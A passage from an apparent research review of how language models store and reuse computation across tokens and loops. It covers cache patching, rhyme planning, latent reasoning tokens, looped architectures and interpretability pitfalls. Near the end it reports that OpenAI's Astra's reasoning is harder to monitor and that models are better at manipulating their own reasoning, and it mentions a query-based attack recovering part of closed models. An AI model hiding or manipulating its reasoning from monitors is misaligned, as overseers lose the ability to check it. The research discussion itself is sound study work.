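Wu and Shomali (2026), in *Written as a Record, Read as an Address*, found much less reuse of stored results. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a few variables with their values, then a line of code that swapped two of the values. They replaced that line's cache entries with those from a prompt that had different values. In 82% of answers, the model applied the swap to the original prompt's values. It gave the other prompt's stored result in only 1.3%.

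The model did use those entries to determine which line to attend to. In one example, b is 18 and c is 20, and the line "a = b + 1" makes the answer 19. When Wu and Shomali replaced that line's entries with those for "a = c + 1", the model output 21. Across all such examples, it gave the answer that matched the replacement entries in 64% of cases, compared with under 1% without the replacement. Blocking attention to the line that gives the value of c reduced the 64% to zero.

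The cache did contain information about the values, even though the model rarely used it. Wu and Shomali hid the lines that listed the values and trained a small add-on that affected only how the model read the cache. Accuracy on the swap task rose from 15% to 61–69%. They acknowledge that the add-on may have done some of the computation itself.

### Preparation or useful leftovers

Later passes may use a cache entry that the model did not learn to prepare for them. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations for why cached features help with later tokens. In pre-caching, the model computes features that don't help with the next token but will help with later ones. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the features that help with the next token happen to be useful later too. Both involve reuse through the cache.

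To separate them, the team changed how it trained the models. Normally, training on an error at token 20 also adjusts what the model computes at token 5, if the prediction at token 20 used that computation. Myopic training blocks this adjustment. The model can still read earlier positions, but it isn't trained to prepare them for later use. The rise in the loss under myopic training measures how much pre-caching helps.

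They first built a task that requires preparation. At each position n, a two-layer model receives a random number x and a switch z, which is 0 or 1, and has to output

y(n) = z(n)·[sin(10·x(n−1)) + … + sin(10·x(n−10))] + (1 − z(n))·x(n)

It is hard to compute ten sines at once when the switch is 1, but easy to compute one at each position and add them up later. With the switch on 30% of the time, the scaled loss was 0.003 after ordinary training and 1.03 after myopic training, compared with 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero. In the ordinary model, probes found each sine at its own position after the first layer, before it was needed.

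The team got a different result with ordinary text. They trained models with the design of GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters, on 64-token sequences.

| Training | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Ordinary, but with earlier keys and values set to zero | 5.33 |

Access to earlier positions lowered the loss by 2.05, and the myopic model achieved 94% of that improvement without learning to prepare anything for later tokens. At this size, most of the benefit came from breadcrumbs. Pre-caching became more important in larger models, up to the largest Wu and colleagues tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters.

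In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) found a larger gap in tiny models trained on children's stories, with a loss of 2.53 after ordinary training and 3.29 after myopic training. Grammatical features were about equally readable after both kinds of training, so the models didn't need pre-caching to learn simple syntax. In Gemma 2 2B, the features that mainly affected later tokens contributed less than others to predictions up to five tokens ahead. The team considers this strong evidence that the ability to predict several tokens ahead comes from breadcrumbs.

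### Planning a rhyme

Rhyming couplets can test whether a model prepares for later tokens, because the first line determines a sound that the model needs only at the end of the second. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku continued the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line ended in "rabbit", and features for that word were active at the line break, before the second line began. Changing these features at the line break changed the ending, but the same change at other tokens had no effect. When the researchers inserted a different planned word in 25 poems, the line ended with it in 70% of cases. The plan also affected the words leading up to the rhyme. Later passes must therefore have used what the cache stored at the line break.

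In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if its representation of a future word causes it both to produce that word (forward planning) and to write a context that leads up to it (backward planning). They studied Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One task was to complete "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "an" because "accountant" comes next. Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an" when it was correct. Suppressing the features for the planned word made "an" less likely, and strengthening them made it more likely.

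This is evidence of planning, but not of reuse between tokens. The accountant feature and the choice of "an" occur in the same pass, so the pass that produces "accountant" might compute the word again.

The couplet experiments do test reuse. Near the end of the second line, the Qwen models attended back to the end of the first line and retrieved features for its sound. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced those features with features for another sound, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Even without this replacement, they rhymed correctly only about 60% of the time. However, the altered second lines didn't lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original ones did. The models used the stored sound to choose the last word but showed little sign of planning the line around it.

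In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested whether later passes use the rhyme information present at the line break of a couplet. Probes could predict the coming rhyme from that position in the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they tested. They then replaced the state at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this produced the other rhyme in up to 63% of samples, a rough estimate based on only five pairs of prompts. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect at any layer. Replacing the state at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in both models, so their later passes were still getting the rhyme from that word.

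### Reasoning through latent tokens

Some models replace written reasoning with latent tokens, which are vectors that the model feeds back to itself as input instead of words. Liang and Pan (2026) studied one such design, CODI, in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* During training, the same model learns to solve problems both with written steps and with six latent tokens, and its state just before the answer has to be similar in both cases. Their main model had only three layers.

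They used the arithmetic task described earlier for looped models, again taking remainders after division by 50. For the inputs 3, 4 and 5, the intermediate result is 3 × 4 + 1 = 13. The next step gives 13 × 5 + 1 = 66, so the answer is 16.

On these two-step problems, probes could read the intermediate result at all six latent tokens with almost perfect accuracy. To find out where the model used it, Liang and Pan altered the second input and then restored the original state at one position at a time. Restoring the marker that starts the latent tokens could bring accuracy back to 100%. Restoring the first latent token recovered about 80%, the second about 70%, and later ones nothing. When they altered the last input instead, restoring the latent tokens never helped, but restoring the marker just before the answer did. The last input therefore bypassed the latent tokens, and the model combined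 it with the intermediate result only at the end.

Two more tests show how the intermediate result reached the answer. The first blocked attention from the answer marker to the latent tokens and the markers around them, which cut accuracy to 3.8%, and then made one position visible again. The second replaced the state at one position with the state from a problem with the same last input but a different intermediate result.

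| Position | Accuracy when only this position is visible | Switches to the other problem's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 4.9% | 90.1% |
| Latent token 1 | 87% | 80.1% |
| Latent token 2 | 97% | 71.5% |
| Latent token 5 | 47% | 0.5% |
| Latent token 6 | 28% | 0% |

Changing the start marker usually changed the answer. The answer marker couldn't get the necessary information directly from the start marker, so the latent tokens must have passed it on. They could have recomputed the original result from the first two inputs, which were still in the cache, but they usually didn't. This is good evidence that the model carried the result forward. The late latent tokens also contained the result, but replacing their states had little effect, probably because the answer marker could read earlier copies.

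Longer problems did not produce longer chains. With three steps, both intermediate results were readable in most training runs. With four or more, usually only the last one or two were, even in problems with 31 steps, and adding latent tokens didn't reliably help. The model could skip the earlier steps because the answer depends mostly on the last few inputs. As in the looped version of the task, many steps discard information by turning different numbers into the same result. With random multipliers from 1 to 49, only 20 of the 49 keep all numbers distinct, so the chance that the last four multipliers all do is (20/49)⁴, or about 3%.

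When Liang and Pan replaced 50 with a prime number such as 41, every step kept all numbers distinct. Accuracy dropped sharply, and even the last intermediate result was no longer readable during the latent tokens. A second task, in which they could directly control how much information each step discarded, showed the same pattern.

A patched hidden state can affect later tokens both through the cache and through the vector the model feeds back. *SCIT* (Ding, Huang and Yang, 2026) tested these two routes separately on word problems. In a GPT-2-sized CODI model, replacing the latent tokens' cached values made the predicted new answer score highest in almost every case. Replacing only the keys or only the current hidden state had much less effect. In 8-billion-parameter models that could solve the tasks, replacing the latent tokens' cache never worked, but replacing the prompt's cache worked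 in 97–100% of cases. A larger model may therefore produce latent tokens without relying on them.

Even meaningless tokens can hold results. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), models received 100 dots before answering an addition problem. Replacing only the cache at the dots with the cache from a different problem made the models give that problem's answer in 13% of cases. The dots were the same in both prompts, so their text couldn't have conveyed the difference.

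### Why the same feature appears at many tokens

Suppose a text mentions Italy at token 3, and a feature for Italy is active at tokens 10, 20 and 30. The model may have read the feature from token 10 when it processed token 20, or it may have attended to the original word separately at all three tokens. The kind of persistence that Luo and colleagues measured with sparse autoencoders could arise either way. A new word, such as "Rome", may also have reactivated the feature.

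Weight sharing is another explanation. Rofin and colleagues point out that because the same weights run at every position, a feature that is useful at one position can also appear where it has no use. They tested this with sequences that began with random tokens and continued with whichever token had been most frequent among them. Knowing the most frequent token so far doesn't help predict the random part, but ordinary models represented this token there. It was least readable in models that had separate weights for the two parts and couldn't learn pre-caching. Sharing the weights again made it more readable, even without pre-caching.

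To find out whether the feature at token 20 came from token 10, researchers would have to replace the cache entries at token 10 but leave those for the original word intact. If the feature stayed the same, it probably came from somewhere else.

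## How far do these tests reach on current models?

Researchers need a model's weights to read or change its hidden states. Few looped models have public weights, and those that do are much smaller than the leading commercial models. They also differ from one another in several ways at once.

### Isolating one cause

Ouro and Huginn differ in training loss, input injection, size, data and number of loops, any of which could explain why they maintain content differently. Wang and Reid had only one pre-trained model of each design. The ordinary model in the comparison, Qwen3.6-27B, is about as deep as Huginn (64 layers against 68 layer applications) but has almost eight times as many parameters.

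To isolate a cause, researchers would have to train models that differ in only one factor and trace the same concepts through each. Existing comparisons of models with and without injection measured only performance. A fuller experiment could combine three factors.

| Factor | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Input injection | On every loop | At the start only |
| Training loss | At every loop end | On the last loop only |
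| Number of loops in training | Fixed | Random |

This gives eight designs. Training each from three random starts would take 24 runs, all with the same data, optimiser and number of tokens. Injection adds a matrix that merges the input with the state, so the models without injection could keep that matrix and feed it a constant vector to give both versions the same number of parameters.

Experiments should account for the number of loops because varying it may act as weak supervision. Huginn's training loss applied only to the final prediction, but the number of loops before that prediction varied, so the output layer had to work with states from many depths. Wang and Reid found that the logit lens predicted Huginn's next token at 15–25% of positions throughout the loops. For Ouro, it did so at 1–7% of positions in the middle of a loop and 64–71% at the loop ends. For Qwen, the figure never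 exceeded 9% between layers 8 and 40. They consider the random loop count a plausible explanation for Huginn's result.

Training must also last long enough. Gao and colleagues trained two versions of their 6-billion-parameter model, one that ran each layer twice in a row and one that repeated the whole stack. The version that repeated each layer scored lower on benchmarks until about 1.2 trillion tokens, then overtook the other. Huginn's entire training used 800 billion tokens. Internal mechanisms might also change late in training, so researchers should repeat their tests on versions of each model saved during training.

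Comparing looped models with ordinary ones is also difficult because each extra loop adds to the computation needed for training. Gao and colleagues estimate that a fair counterpart to Ouro would be an ordinary model with about 10.4 billion parameters, and a fair counterpart to Huginn would have 112 billion. In their own comparison, they instead matched models by how long each training update took on the same hardware. The larger looped model did about 1.42 times as much nominal computation as its ordinary counterpart in that time, so "equal compute" can mean different things in different studies.

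### When the recording is wrong

Researchers usually record activations with a hook, a function that saves a layer's output each time the layer runs. In a looped model, an unmodified hook keeps only the output from the last loop, because each run overwrites the one before. Someone comparing "layer 10 on loop 1" with "layer 10 on loop 4" could then be comparing the fourth loop with itself, and would find perfect similarity.

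Patching can go wrong in the same way. A hook that replaces a layer's output will do so on every loop unless it tracks the loop number. An edit meant for loop 2 would then apply to all four loops, and in Ouro the number of loops edited strongly affects the result.

Wang and Reid avoided both problems by giving each of their nodes its own hook. Counting loops and layers from 0, the node numbers are

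Ouro: node = 48·loop + layer

Huginn's core: node = 2 + 4·loop + layer

Each hook counts its layer's runs and acts only on the one assigned to it. The numbering has to follow the order in which the layers run. In Gao and colleagues' models, the number would be 2·layer + repetition.

Wang and Reid also describe three faults that corrupt the results without causing an error message.

| Fault | Consequence | Remedy |
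|---|---|---|
| Huginn's code can run every loop without tracking gradients | Every Jacobian through the loops is exactly zero | Request gradients for all loops |
| Huginn draws a new random starting state for each run | Averages mix different computations | Fix the random seed and turn off added noise |
| Gradient checkpointing runs layers again to save memory | The hooks lose count | Turn it off |

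The software checks that the Jacobian is non-zero on every loop, that each layer gives different activations on different runs, and that the last recorded state reproduces the model's output scores exactly. It also checks that repeating a run gives bit-for-bit identical results.

These checks show that the researchers recorded the right numbers. They can't show that the interpretation of those numbers is right.

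### Networks with a known mechanism

In a synthetic task such as Zhou and colleagues' Mealy machines, a simulator gives the correct result at every step, but it doesn't show how a trained model reaches that result. Liang and colleagues' two designs, for example, solved the same kind of task in different ways.

Researchers can set a network's weights by hand or compile them from a program, so that they know the mechanism in advance and can check whether a test identifies it correctly. Toy networks A and B are small examples of such networks, and network C shows how this kind of check can expose a misleading test.

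Network C stores two numbers, the content x and a copy m of the last input. If the current input e equals m, C carries x forward without recomputing it. Otherwise, it sets both x and m to e. Suppose all three networks start with their content and input at 1. The table gives the content one pass after each intervention.

| Intervention | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input set to 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
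| Content set to 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Whole state set to 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |

The first and third tests make C look like B, which mostly recomputes its content. Only the second test, which leaves m alone, shows that C doesn't rebuild x while its input stays the same. Cutting the input and overwriting the whole state would therefore both give the wrong answer about C.

Failure on a hand-built network proves that a test can mislead, but a test that works there may still fail on a trained network. Hand-built networks usually store each piece of content once, in a clean code, while trained networks have overlapping features, spare copies and components that compensate for damage.

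Researchers often don't know which intermediate steps a model takes when it answers questions in natural language. Wang and Reid asked Ouro and Huginn what currency the boot-shaped country used before 2002. For each concept, they counted the combinations of layer and position at which related words helped reconstruct the hidden state. Ouro correctly answered the Italian lira. Its count for Italy rose to 390 by the last loop, while its count for the euro fell from 259 on the second loop to 188. Huginn answered "the Euro", and words related to Italy and the lira appeared only five times across all its loops. Huginn probably never took the intermediate step of identifying Italy, so this question would be a poor test of whether it carries that step forward.

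The choice of decoder also affects such counts. Wang and Reid compared this method with taking the lens's top eight words and found little overlap between the words selected, averaging 0.07–0.24 on a scale where 1 means identical. Most of their conclusions held under both methods, but two did not.

### Codes that linear tests miss

Linear probes, CKA and averaged Jacobians can all miss content that changes form in a nonlinear way. Suppose a state has two axes. On the first pass, axis 1 holds a yes/no fact c, stored as +1 or −1, and axis 2 holds an unrelated value k, also +1 or −1. All four combinations are equally common. The second pass multiplies the two values and stores the product on axis 1:

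(c, k) → (c·k, k)

No information is lost, because multiplying the two new values gives c·k·k = c, and another pass of the same operation would restore the original state. Yet three methods would suggest that c had disappeared. The best-fitting linear probe for c on the second pass gives each answer a probability of 50%. The derivative of the new axis 1 with respect to c is k, which averages to 0. CKA between the two passes is 0.5, all of it from k.

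Something similar could happen in the conversion that Wang and Reid propose between Ouro's loops. The model's internal representation changes quickly near the end of a loop. One layer before the end of the last loop, the logit lens agrees with the model's final prediction for only 71% of tokens.

A nonlinear decoder would recover c in this example, but a sufficiently flexible decoder can recover almost anything. If researchers used all of Ouro's own layers and loops to decode the token vectors of the currency riddle, the decoder would find "lira" in them before Ouro had processed the riddle. Those vectors contain the information needed to infer the answer, but not the answer itself. In a model with input injection, that information is available on every loop, so a flexible decoder could "find" the answer on every loop.

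One safeguard is to train the same decoder on the input vectors alone and see how much its score improves when it receives a hidden state instead. Another is to limit the decoder to operations that the next layer could perform.

### Counting the patches

Ouro applies a layer 192 times, so a prompt of 100 tokens has

192 × 100 = 19,200

places to patch. Testing each place separately takes 19,200 patched runs for one pair of prompts, or 1.92 million for 100 pairs. Researchers can save about half the work by storing the earlier states and running only the layers after the patch. Patching from one loop to another takes more runs, because each of the four loops can receive a state from any of the other three. That gives 12 combinations of loops, 48 layers and 100 positions, or 57,600 patches. Testing every pair of places together, to detect interactions that single patches miss, would take about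 184 million.

Attribution patching is much cheaper. It uses a gradient to estimate what each patch would do:

estimated effect = (h_donor − h_recipient) · (gradient of the score at h_recipient)

We can estimate the effect of patching at all 19,200 places with one run of the donor prompt, one run of the recipient prompt and one gradient calculation. The estimates are accurate only if the score changes roughly in proportion to the state. Suppose a later layer outputs 0 until a value exceeds 1 and outputs the excess after that. If the recipient's value is 0 and the donor's is 2, the real patch raises the output by 1. But the gradient at 0 is 0, so the estimated effect is 0.

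Such errors have more chances to build up in loops, because the gradient passes through every later application of the block. Huginn's gradient-tracking fault would be especially misleading, since it would make every estimated effect within the loops exactly zero. A reasonable compromise is to rank the places by their estimates, run real patches on the top few hundred, and test a random sample of the rest to see how many effects the estimates missed.

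Jacobian lenses fitted to single loops can be combined to describe longer spans in Ouro, but not reliably in Huginn. Wang and Reid multiplied the matrices for Ouro's separate loops, and the product matched a directly fitted lens with a cosine similarity of 0.94 to 1.00. For Huginn, the similarity was only 0.25 to 0.84, so long spans require a direct fit.

### What is known about OpenAI's Astra

Outsiders cannot use any of these methods on a closed model, and they may not know whether the model loops. The best-known case is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. The claim that it loops comes from The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* (2026). In *Astra*, a blog post of 2 September, Reece (2026) says the story appeared the previous night and describes the reported technique as recurrent depth, another name for looping.

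Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on social media that the computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, had a depth "within a factor of two of GPT-4". The post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* (2026) quotes the reply, in which Pachocki neither confirmed nor denied looping. A model with twice as many layers as GPT-4 and no loops would fit his description, as would one with half as many layers that ran four times. The post's estimate of three or four loops is a guess.

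Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…*, states as fact that part of Astra uses looping. According to Kahn, Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's written reasoning legible, and Pachocki promised more details later.

Two OpenAI publications from the same week don't establish whether Astra uses looping. The *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but doesn't mention the architecture. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki doesn't mention looping either, but writes that OpenAI is becoming less able to rely on monitoring written reasoning. He gives three reasons: models increasingly mix reasoning with communication and tool use, they are better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing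 anything down.

The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka was still referring to "rumors" about the architecture on 9 September. He also thought The Information might have meant another technique or misunderstood looping. In early September 2026, the evidence consisted of press reports and staff remarks that, as Kahn relayed them, implied some looping. Neither of OpenAI's two documents described the design.

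### What outsiders can test

People without access to the weights can measure how much a model does before it writes anything. They can forbid written reasoning and record how long a task, in human working time, the model can still complete. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, earlier research found that this time doubled when the number of layers grew by a factor of 1.3, though the post warns that the figure is uncertain. If it held, a model twice as deep could handle tasks about six times as long:

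2^(ln 2 / ln 1.3) ≈ 6.2

The figure comes from models with different numbers of layers, and the post expects repeated layers to have a smaller effect.

A high score on such a test wouldn't show that a model loops. Raschka points out that ordinary layers also compute in hidden states before the next token, and that a larger model could have the same effect. Pachocki attributes the improvement in unwritten reasoning to better pretraining. Response times aren't conclusive either, because they also depend on the model's size, the hardware and how many requests the company processes together.

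Outsiders have occasionally recovered part of a closed model. TweakTown's *Researchers break into OpenAI's and Google's AI models revealing hidden secrets* describes an attack that used ordinary queries to recover the layer that turns a model's final state into token scores. Both companies have since introduced defences. Even with that layer, researchers couldn't apply a logit lens to a closed model's loops, because they would lack the intermediate hidden states.

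Users also can't run the tests that distinguish carrying content forward from recomputing it. They can change a prompt or edit the text between tokens, but they can't replace the input partway through the loops for a single token. Nor can they tell whether the number of loops is adjustable. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher quoted in the same post, notes that Pachocki's statement would be consistent with a number that is low now but easy to raise.

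Gao and colleagues' 20-billion-parameter model is open source, so researchers can study looping in it at a larger scale than in Ouro or Huginn. It runs 27 layers twice each, so patching every layer application at every token of a 100-token prompt would take 5,400 runs. But each layer repeats immediately, so the model has no boundary between full loops like the one where Ouro's content seems to change form. Results from this model might not apply to Astra, since the order in which Astra repeats its layers, if it repeats them, isn't public.
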